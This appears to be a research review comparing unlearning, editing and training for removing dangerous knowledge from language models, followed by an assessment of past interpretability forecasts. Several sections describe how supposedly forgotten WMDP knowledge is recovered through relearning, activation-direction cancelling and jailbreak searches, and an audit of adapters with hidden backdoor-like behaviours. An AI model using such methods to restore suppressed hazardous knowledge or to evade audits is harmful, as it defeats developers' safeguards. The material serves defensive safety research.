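Most factual updates don't require the model to hold a deep belief. A company that wants its assistant to know the name of a new chief executive can use retrieval, which doesn't change the weights and lets users check the source. The model may abandon a prompted fact in a four-turn debate, but this matters little because users are unlikely to argue against a true one. For thousands of permanent changes, localised fine-tuning is more accurate than editing and faster per fact. For a belief that should affect the model's other reasoning, training on synthetic documents is the best method so far.

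Some evidence still favors editing when a developer wants to add a few short, isolated facts to the weights, has only one example of each, and doesn't want to write more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. When both methods did about the same damage to unrelated facts, a version of MEMIT carried new facts over to paraphrases much better than a constrained form of fine-tuning did. Editing 500 facts took 40 to 70 minutes on one GPU. But editing has this advantage only when training examples are scarce, and a language model can write paraphrases to train on in seconds.

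As a way to control what a model knows, editing now does worse than training on most of the comparisons that matter to a developer, even though single facts looked like the most favourable case for it. Editing may be more valuable for testing ideas about how models store knowledge, although the work on localisation shows that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a fact was stored.

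## Removing knowledge through internals compared with training it away

Editing replaces one answer with another, and a developer can check the result by asking the model. Unlearning is harder to check, because a model that has lost a piece of knowledge can give the same answers as one that still has it but doesn't express it. Access to a model's internals should therefore help most with unlearning, but so far it has helped mainly by exposing removals that failed. The most durable removals have come from controlling what a model learned in the first place.

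### Hidden or absent

Suppose a model's score for the right answer to a dangerous question is k − s, where k comes from stored knowledge and s from anything that suppresses the answer. At first k = 4 and s = 0. A developer trains the model to bring the score to zero with the loss ½(k − s)². The gradients for k and s are equal in size and opposite in sign, so training lowers k as fast as it raises s and stops at k = s = 2. The model no longer favours the right answer, but it keeps half the knowledge, and anything that weakens s will make it favour that answer again. Nobody could distinguish this model from one with k = s = 0 by looking only at the answer.

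Carefully designed relearning tests can show whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. A model that recovers a fact after training on it may have learned it again. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts and testing them on others of the same kind, which the models couldn't infer from the first set. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on later work, accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. Since the training didn't contain the tested facts, most of that accuracy must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

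Ratios like this need care, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If accuracy falls from 80 to 25 per cent and then rises to 70.4 per cent, it is at 88 per cent of its original level but has regained only 83 per cent of what it lost.

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but changed questions and strategic prompts could still draw out some of it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. That is the highest rate, so it doesn't show how badly unlearning usually fails.

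### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test that much of the research on dangerous knowledge uses. The published version has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, down from 4,157 in the first version. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of something dangerous, so that the benchmark wouldn't help an attacker.

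Li and colleagues also held back 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which supports using WMDP as a proxy. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, called CUT in the first version. It starts with a steering vector u, the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some dangerous subject and on "You are an expert at" it. Fine-tuning then minimises

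‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c·u)‖² + α‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²,

where x is text on the dangerous subject, y is ordinary text from Wikipedia, h is the original model's activation at one layer and h′ is the activation of the model in training. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text towards those of a novice, and the second keeps everything else as it was. If h(x) = (4, 1), u = (−1, 2) and c = 3, the target is (1, 7). Only three layers change. The text for x came from research papers and code repositories, so the model never trained on the benchmark's questions.

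The published version changed the method to RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which keeps the second term but replaces the novice target with a large vector in a random direction, so that the later layers receive activations they can't use. The table gives the results for CUT and three earlier unlearning methods. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench tests conversation.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
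|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr after LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr after SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr after SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Zephyr after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi, 34 billion parameters | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

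CUT brought both models close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it did much less damage than the other methods. Zephyr lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall and kept its scores in college biology and computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security, the nearest harmless subjects, fell sharply. A medical researcher would notice the drop in virology more than the drop in the average.

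Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned models. Probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half. An automated search for jailbreaks got an answer from the original Yi in under 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They concluded that CUT did more than mask the knowledge. However, the jailbreak test used only one prompt from each subject, and the probes read activations that CUT had already disturbed. A probe will find nothing if the weights that recall a fact are intact but receive scrambled input.

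Later work on RMU supports this. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that a small Gemma model chose option A on 62 per cent of questions after RMU, compared with 25 per cent before. Some of its low score therefore came from a tendency to answer A. The paper also cites an investigation by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant part of the lost knowledge by cancelling a single direction in the activations. They suggested that RMU works partly by training the model to recognise harmful prompts and overwrite the residual stream with a large vector.

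RMU is hard to classify as either training or control through internals. It fine-tunes a model on a data set by gradient descent and produces an ordinary model, but its loss is computed from activations rather than answers, so it requires access to the internals. It is therefore guided training, but with very little guidance, because the developer picks a layer and a random direction without finding out where the model holds the knowledge. RMU's scores are good evidence that activations are a convenient target for training, but not that locating knowledge helps to remove it.

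### Switching off the concept

Farrell and colleagues tried a method that does depend on finding the right concepts. They looked for SAE features that fire often on text related to biological weapons and rarely on Wikipedia. Whenever such a feature fired, they set it to a fixed negative value. To be sure the model had known the answers, they used only questions it got right in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions.

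For example, one feature fires on text about natural selection and mutation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model originally gave the right option a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero changed nothing, but setting it to about −20 moved almost all the probability to one wrong option, with little effect on ordinary text. The −20 setting worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the options. A model that had lost the fact would be more likely to spread probability across the options than to put nearly all of it on one wrong answer, so the intervention seems to replace knowledge as much as remove it.

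With 10 to 20 features, the method lowered biosecurity scores about as much as RMU did. It reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but it harmed the prediction of ordinary text less. Farrell and colleagues judged that the approach would need either much better SAEs or a much better way of intervening to succeed.

They also tested whether the features' meaning mattered. They kept each feature as a trigger, but when it fired they pushed the activations along an unrelated feature's direction. This made removal much less effective in one Gemma model but made no difference in the other, which suggests that in the second model the SAE served only to detect biology, and almost any large disturbance to the activations would then have removed the knowledge.

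None of this changes the weights, so a relearning test would be irrelevant. Like other forms of steering, the method could only protect a model that runs on its developer's own computers.

Later research has focused on side effects. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes the intervention depend on the context and reports that the model keeps more harmless knowledge than with Farrell and colleagues' method. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) trains SAEs on contrasting data to make removal more selective, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines the effect of having more features, a question Farrell and colleagues had left open. Better features could make these interventions more precise filters on a hosted model. To remove knowledge from a model that people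 can download, developers would have to use the features to decide which weights to change.

### Aiming at the place where a model recalls facts

One way to do that is to locate the components that recall the knowledge and train only those. Phillip Guo and colleagues tried this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), using facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They distinguished components that look up a fact from the broader set that affects the output, which includes components that only pass the answer along. Unlearning confined to the lookup components held up better across question formats and under relearning, with fewer side effects than the alternatives. Confining it to components found by tracing the output worked less well.

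This fits the toy model at the start of the section, where training can't lower the score by raising s if it can change only the part that supplies k. It also qualifies Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is little help in choosing where to edit. The location may hardly matter if the only test is the model's answer, but it should matter more if the old fact has to be removed.

Removing single facts about athletes, however, is a much smaller task than removing a whole subject. According to 新智元, when Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to make Llama lose individual facts, 15 of the 18 facts they tried took between 44 and 273 neurons each. When they intervened on the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez, apparently because the remaining clues still pointed to a famous Latin American writer. The neurons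 also serve harmless purposes. One, for example, adds "John" when the model names either a password cracker or a Gospel. Removing every neuron involved in thousands of facts about hacking would therefore do a good deal of other damage to the model.

### The Anthropic Fellows' neuron study

In their second article, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap move from single facts to models that others had already put through unlearning. They first test neurons as tools for steering models and detecting harmful text, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons for each task. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than searching for keywords or similar passages.

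A blind audit of 68 small LoRA adapters showed that neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to label. Fifty-eight adapters gave a model a hidden behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in its reward, and the other ten were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
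| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings from neurons | 75% |

One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit's prompts never mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the verdicts, although it had descriptions of each adapter's training.

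Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. When the models answered its questions in the usual way, by picking a letter from A to D, some scored close to chance. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. A model might give each letter a probability of 25 per cent but still give the right answer's text twice the probability of any other. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer's text still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

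The other nine may not have forgotten. On dangerous text, unlearning had shifted the models' activations in a common direction. For two of the methods, cancelling this shift alone raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. A model that scores below half on the second test would count as having forgotten most of the answers, so even a better test of the outputs can miss knowledge that the weights still hold.

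Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the models' knowledge was hidden. In the methods that looked most successful on the usual test, text about cybersecurity seems to disrupt the model's computation whenever it appears, like the trigger of a backdoor. Such training may reward this. The developer trains on documents about a subject and then tests the model with new questions, and recognising the subject is an easier way to generalise from the documents to the questions than finding and erasing each fact. RMU's loss almost directly requires this, because it calls for one kind of activation on dangerous text and the usual kind elsewhere.

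In the second group, which includes gradient ascent (training against the unwanted text directly) and TAR, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers and then disappear near the output. Some neurons that are active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, or several hundred times stronger with TAR. In a few of the models, restoring dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The suppression is a by-product of training, and there is no sign that the models withheld answers on purpose.

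Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. The study is strong evidence about those methods because it combines a better test of outputs with interventions that reversed the effect. However, it covers only one subject and uses multiple-choice questions, and ranking an answer first does not show that a model could carry out an attack. The study also shows an advantage of internals in diagnosing how the knowledge survived, but not in removing it, so a developer would still need a method for removal.

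Researchers should at least score methods differently once they know that the methods hide knowledge, but they have been slow to do so. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, measures its WMDP results by accuracy on the benchmark's questions and on MMLU. The relearning and ranking tests exist because accuracy can't distinguish erasing knowledge from refusing to answer.

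### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

If dangerous knowledge is mixed with everything else in a finished model, a developer could try to keep it separate during training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the training program masks the gradients differently depending on the text. For a document about a dangerous subject, the mask might let through only the gradients for one region of the network, so the other weights don't learn from that document. After training, the developer deletes the region.

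Suppose two weights, a and b, both start at zero and add up to the model's score on a dangerous question, and training raises that score to 2. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends with a = b = 1, so deleting b still leaves a score of 1. If the mask blocks updates to a, training ends with a = 0 and b = 2, and deleting b returns the score to 0.

Gradient routing is a particularly strong form of guided training. The developer decides in advance where the model will keep the knowledge, so there is no need to find it later. One training run also produces two models, one with that region and one without. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the public a model with the dangerous knowledge removed and give approved users, such as virologists, an unrestricted one. With gradient routing, the second model would cost almost nothing extra. The drawbacks are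 that the developer must choose the subjects before the most expensive stage of training, and that ordinary documents also contain dangerous facts.

A later version from Anthropic's fellowship programme handles the second problem better. An unofficial summary of that work, *selective gradient masking*, reports that the method removed dangerous knowledge while preserving general ability better than filtering the data did, especially when some documents were mislabelled. Restoring the removed abilities also took seven times as much retraining as it did after ordinary unlearning. This is a clear improvement, but ordinary unlearning is a weak standard. If an attacker can undo it in 100 training steps, the new method raises that to only 700. The experiments also used models far smaller than any a developer would release, so the result may not hold at a useful size.

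### Filtering and distillation

The most direct alternative is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

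The relearning test usually checks whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge, but a filtered model has nothing to recover, so in the same test the attacker has to teach it the subject. No method can be expected to do much better, because any model able to learn biology can learn this part of it. Filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore does most to protect models whose weights are public, where other safeguards are easy to remove.

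Filtering pretraining data also has practical problems. Labelling billions of documents is expensive and error-prone, and a chemistry textbook may be harmless apart from a few pages. A developer who later wants to remove something else has to train the model again. A company that adapts somebody else's model can't filter the data that model was pretrained on.

Distillation is meant to achieve the same durability starting from an existing model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this by applying an ordinary unlearning method, such as RMU, and then training a randomly initialized network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. One set of models had learned English and Korean and was meant to lose the Korean, while another was meant to lose some kinds of arithmetic. The new network trained on the same text as the original, including the Korean, but it copied the outputs of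 an unlearned model that no longer showed any Korean, so it had little from which to learn the language.

The copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and nearly as well as models trained on filtered data. A variant that partly randomises the unlearned model's weights, instead of starting afresh, achieved similar durability with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. That is still a lot of computing for a large model, but a laboratory that already distils its models to make smaller ones could get some of this protection with little extra computing.

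Distillation gets around the weakness of output-based training, because suppressed knowledge stays in the teacher's weights and the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs. This requires the suppression to be complete. A teacher that gives four answers a probability of 25 per cent each passes on nothing about which is right, but one that gives the right answer 28 per cent and the others 24 passes on a little, which a student trained on enough text might learn. Shone and Dunlap's results for 14 models suggest that many unlearned models would still pass on some of this information. Their ranking test could be used to find the models suitable for distillation, and this may be the most practical way to combine the two families of methods.

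### What a fair comparison would need

These results can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, subjects and attacks. The robustness figures are especially hard to compare, because each depends on how much retraining the researchers tried. A better measure would be the amount of training that restores half of an unlearned model's lost accuracy, divided by the amount that brings a model that never saw the material to the same level. If the unlearned model needs 2 million tokens and the other model needs 200 million, the ratio is 0.01. A ratio near 1 would mean that removal had worked about as well as never teaching the subject.

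Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether using internals helps. It would use one training corpus and one architecture, at a size that developers release. One model would train on filtered data, one with gradient routing, and a third on everything. From the third, the researchers would make separate versions using RMU, unlearning confined to the components that recall the knowledge, and distillation. All the methods would use the same labels, mistakes included, and the researchers would match the versions on how much they lost in general ability and in neighbouring subjects such as virology. A separate team would then attack each model with the same budget and test it on facts left out of the team's own training data.

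The most informative comparison would be between confined unlearning and distillation, since both start from a finished model. If confined unlearning were as durable as distillation and used a small fraction of the compute, control through internals would have beaten training on a task that developers care about. The evidence so far suggests this is unlikely for whole subjects, because they contain too many facts and the neurons involved have many other uses. It is more plausible for a short list of specific facts, which would also take far fewer resources to test.

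## How past predictions about interpretability have fared

Predicting whether control through internals will match training requires extrapolating from mixed results like these, and people in the field have publicly made such forecasts for several years. Few of those forecasts both gave a probability and now have a clear outcome, and many are about understanding models or detecting problems in them rather than control. The record is still useful because it shows where forecasters went wrong and how much their success depended on the questions they chose.

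### Turner's forecast and his readers' answers

In March 2023, Alex Turner estimated the probability that simple arithmetic could edit a language model's values. His conjecture was that the method could quickly remove or modify an influence on the model's decisions, such as a tendency to be nice, without any fine-tuning. His estimate started at 60 per cent, fell to 35 per cent on 4 March, and rose to 65 per cent five days later, after he saw further results and learned about related work.

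His forecasts about the maze network had been slightly cautious. He gave a 30 per cent chance that his first idea for a second vector would work, and it did. He also gave an 80 per cent chance that the cheese vector would clearly work in at least 7 of 14 related networks. It clearly worked in 12 and did not clearly fail in the other two.

He then asked readers to predict what his team would find in GPT-2. Three answered every question, and the table gives some of their answers.

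| Question | Readers' probabilities | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least one vector work? | 85%, 90%, 95% | Yes |
| Will a "love" vector work? | 80%, 70%, 70% | Yes |
| Will a "speaking French" vector work? | 85%, 80%, 95% | No, after about an hour of trying |
| Will an "accepting death" vector work? | 80%, 20%, 70% | Unclear: a "want to die" vector made one text more resigned to death |
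| Will it be hard to avoid substantial damage to abilities? | 50%, 25%, 25% | No, with well-chosen settings |

Turner's forecast came true in a limited sense, because the vector made from "Love" and "Hate" worked without any training. But GPT-2 only continues text, so this result falls short of changing what a model decides to do. His larger claim, about deep changes to a model's values, is still unsettled.

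The readers were most wrong about French. They all thought it at least 80 per cent likely that the method would make the model write French, but at first it didn't. One person later succeeded by adding 56 vectors made from sentences that began in English and ended in French. A reply argued that so many vectors would mostly overwrite the original text, and that GPT-2 probably couldn't write complicated French anyway. If it couldn't, the first failure was due to the model's limits as much as the method's.

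The answer to the question about damage depends heavily on how damage is judged. Turner had said the team would settle it by its own qualitative judgement, and the team found that a "wedding" vector improved GPT-2's predictions of sentences about weddings without making its other predictions worse. In broader tests since then, such as SteerScope, strong steering has usually done some damage. A reader who answered 25 per cent was right by the team's standard but would probably have been wrong by SteerScope's.

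Readers were more doubtful about truth-telling, with answers of 10, 25 and 50 per cent. Even the most optimistic expected it to be easier to make a model less truthful than more truthful.

### Casper's ten predictions

Turner mostly asked whether steering would work at all, while Stephen Casper asked whether SAEs would be useful. On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper appeared later that month and was about Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main products. The full list of predictions survives in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The last column of the table is used to score the forecasts.

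| What the paper would contain | Probability | Did it? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tuning through SAE features beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
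| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's data did not exercise | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Researchers find and fix a new fault that was not in the SAE's data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. The SAE's reconstruction error reveals anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
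| 9. The model trains to behave well while something disturbs its SAE features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10. Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

Casper expected the first three because researchers had already done similar things, but he thought none would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. Items 4, 6 and 10 bear most directly on whether control through internals can match training. He thought item 4 was worth trying, but regarded it as fine-tuning rather than interpretability. Item 6 would be useful only if SAEs could compete with screening the training data, and he doubted that they would. For item 10, he suggested repeating a random sample of the edits in the MEMIT paper, so that researchers couldn't choose edits that suited their features. He expected that Anthropic wouldn't try this, and that it wouldn't work well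 if the company did.

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. It is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. For item 6, Casper's squared error is (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625. His ten squared errors add up to 0.2226, so his Brier score is about 0.022. By the same measure, Turner's three readers scored between 0.25 and 0.33 on the three questions with clear answers (whether any vector would work, love and French), almost entirely because of French.

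Casper's score looks excellent partly because of the questions he chose. Someone who had given the seven harder items no chance would have scored even better on them. He was also fairly lucky. If his probabilities had been exactly right and the items independent, his expected score would have been about 0.10, and all ten items would have turned out the way he thought more likely only a quarter of the time.

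The items were not independent. A team that could use SAEs to edit any behaviour could probably also use them to fix a harmful one, so items 6, 7 and 10 would tend to succeed or fail together. All ten depended on what Anthropic chose to put in one paper, and an experiment that nobody tried counts the same as one that failed, so the seven noes are weaker evidence about SAEs than they seem.

Casper also judged the outcomes himself. Anthropic had found features related to safety. He counted this as a proof of concept for item 3 but not as a success on item 6, because Anthropic's paper hadn't shown that the method was competitive. If a more generous judge had counted item 6 as a success, Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072.

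One reader asked whether the paper's steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic should have chosen the edits before trying to make them with SAEs, then compared the results with fine-tuning, steering or better data. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, since SAEs need a lot of computing power before anyone can use them.

Casper drew a different conclusion, using a rule that scored the paper rather than his forecasts. The paper gained 1 − p for each item it achieved and lost p for each one it missed, where p was the probability he had given that item. Its score was therefore the actual number of successes minus the expected number. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper achieved 3, so it scored −0.74, and Casper wrote that it had underperformed his expectations. But the shortfall is small enough to be bad luck. His probabilities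 for the seven harder items add up to only one expected success, and if those items were independent, there was a 33 per cent chance that none would happen.

### Bets on the following year

The Manifold market gave researchers more time. Traders bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The first three had already happened, so researchers needed five of the other seven. If the items were independent, Casper's original odds implied that a single paper had less than one chance in a thousand of achieving five. The whole field had a better chance over a year, but the 16 per cent that traders still gave it in April 2025, with only weeks left, looks far too high.

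The market resolved no on 2 June 2025. It had only 18 traders, and its creator resolved it by presuming that the achievements hadn't occurred and inviting anyone who disagreed to make the case. The bar was also so high that we can learn little from the result. If researchers had achieved items 4, 6, 8 and 10, SAEs would have become competitive on several important tasks, and the market would still have resolved no.

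Casper had become more optimistic by then. Later in 2024 he made eight new predictions about the next SAE papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and this time every one required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. He gave a 60 per cent chance to SAEs being competitive with fine-tuning and unlearning at finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data. He gave the other seven between 10 and 20 per cent, including 15 per cent each for competitive fine-tuning and arbitrary edits. Neel Nanda had posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The forecast stood at 63 per cent, which Casper thought surprisingly low.

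A member of the DeepMind team objected that "the next paper" was an unreliable deadline because it depends on how researchers divide their results into papers, and he recommended asking what would happen by a fixed date instead. He also thought the probabilities were too high in total, since the team might well publish a paper that reported negative results or didn't compare SAEs with baselines. Casper replied that he did expect 1.65 of the eight to happen, on average.

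Evidence from the next few months mostly went against the optimists. In early 2025, SAEs lost to simpler methods both in AxBench's steering tests and in the DeepMind team's work on detecting harmful intent. The removal of regular expressions did succeed against baselines, and a generous judge might count it towards Nanda's broad question, but regular expressions are hardly a harmful behaviour. If all eight of Casper's new predictions count as failures, his Brier score for them is 0.066. That is three times his earlier score but still looks good, because he had given seven of the eight low probabilities. His least accurate forecast was the 60 per cent he gave to the prediction that mattered most to developers.

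### Forecasts about understanding

Other forecasts ask whether people will understand models, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling them.

The largest set of predictions comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. The group asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. To qualify, the system had to explain its decisions correctly and in a way people could understand, whether or not the decisions were right. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 people answered. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10 to 40 per cent chance, and only 20 per cent of respondents thought it more likely than not.

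The outcome is still unknown, but the forecast looks reasonable in late 2026, because the output of natural language autoencoders still contains false claims and some models' written reasoning has become harder to monitor. For 2043, the same survey's median answer was a 50% chance that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Part of the increase must come from the wording, since "at least some" systems is an easier condition to meet than "typical" ones.

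Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set a stricter test. His question on Manifold is whether, by the end of 2026, anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides the outcome. In May 2026 traders gave it a 26 per cent chance. The market had 789 traders, many more than the one on Casper's list.

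The market grew out of a ROME edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Yudkowsky objected that programmers could already store a fact like that before deep learning. GPT-J could then give directions from Berlin to the tower's new location, but the ROME paper didn't explain how the model worked them out. He also ruled out other familiar things in advance, including spatial coordinates and standard statistical methods. So even an edit that worked perfectly wouldn't count toward a yes, and a yes resolution wouldn't mean that anyone could control the pattern they had found. The market is still open weeks before its deadline.

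In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, with tables where people could record work on them. In a smaller market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), traders bet on what share would have work listed by the start of 2025. The market resolved at 14 per cent, or about 28 problems, up from 12 when it opened in July 2023. Despite the title, a problem counted if there was any work on it, solved or not. Researchers could also have moved on to better problems or not updated the list, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast the field advanced.

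### Goals, roadmaps and a change of mind

Some of the best-known statements about where interpretability is going are plans that don't give probabilities. In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger published a "tech tree" that arranged kinds of transparency from easier to harder. The easiest kinds sometimes let researchers find out what a model is doing, and the hardest would let them be sure that a problem isn't there, even if the model is trying to deceive them. The tree orders achievements without dating them, so nobody can score it, but researchers are still far from the hardest kinds. Orgad and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that using interpretability to make credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

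In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This goal is about detection, not control. Meeting it would take rapid progress, because Anthropic's researchers don't yet consider their interpretability-based monitors reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

In February 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap set a narrower goal with a nearer deadline. The company said that by 1 October it would use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the results were supposed to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company was highly confident about the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability and moderately confident about the parts that did. One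 worry was that there might not be enough time to apply interpretability to a new model before its release.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that interpretability evidence appeared in all recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models. That suggests at least partial success. But the company gave no measure of how much this evidence added beyond behavioural tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the condition it had set.

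Another goal set the same day was easier to judge because it had a clear test. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could build an internal system as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It compared the two on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and the company declared the goal complete nearly three months early. A comparable goal for interpretability might have specified a set of models with hidden faults and required auditors to find more of the faults with interpretability than without it. The goals that Anthropic (2026) listed in October include no dated goal for interpretability, though the company plans to set out new thinking on its alignment goals.

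Nanda's change of mind is harder to turn into a forecast, but it matters because he knows a leading team's unpublished results. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), he compared interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. In July 2025, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he still thought the field was very useful, but perhaps in quite a different way. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the shift as from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

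This doesn't have to mean that Nanda came to see interpretability as less valuable. Suppose he had first given it a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and later a 60 per cent chance of producing 10. The expected benefit would have risen from 5 to 6. But someone with the first view would expect little for years and then perhaps a breakthrough, while someone with the second would expect a steady supply of modest tools. The second expectation fits the period since then fairly well. Nanda's revised view was also about safety in general, and control was only a small part of it.

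### Demonstrations and competitive tools

The table puts the main forecasts and goals together, leaving out Hubinger's undated tree. "Open" means open in early December 2026.

| Date | Forecast or goal | Probability | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Turner: arithmetic on activations modifies language models | 65% | Yes, in a limited sense | Control |
| July 2023 | Manifold: share of 200 problems with work listed by 2025 | – | 14% | Understanding |
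| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: users can know AI's true reasons in 2028 | Median of 10–40% | Open | Explanation |
| May 2024 | Casper: three demonstrations with SAEs | 80–99% | All three | Understanding and control |
| May 2024 | Casper: seven harder uses of SAEs | 5–25% | None in the paper | Control and detection |
| 2024 to 2025 | Manifold: eight of Casper's ten items within a year | 16% in April 2025 | No | Control and detection |
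| Late 2024 | Casper: SAEs remove harmful behaviour as well as training does | 60% | No clear success in the following months | Control |
| April 2025 | Amodei: interpretability detects most problems by 2027 | – | Open | Detection |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: interpretability adds to behavioural tests by October | Moderate confidence | Retired, no measurement published | Detection |
| By end of 2026 | Manifold: a pattern unfamiliar in 2006 | 26% in May 2026 | Open | Understanding |

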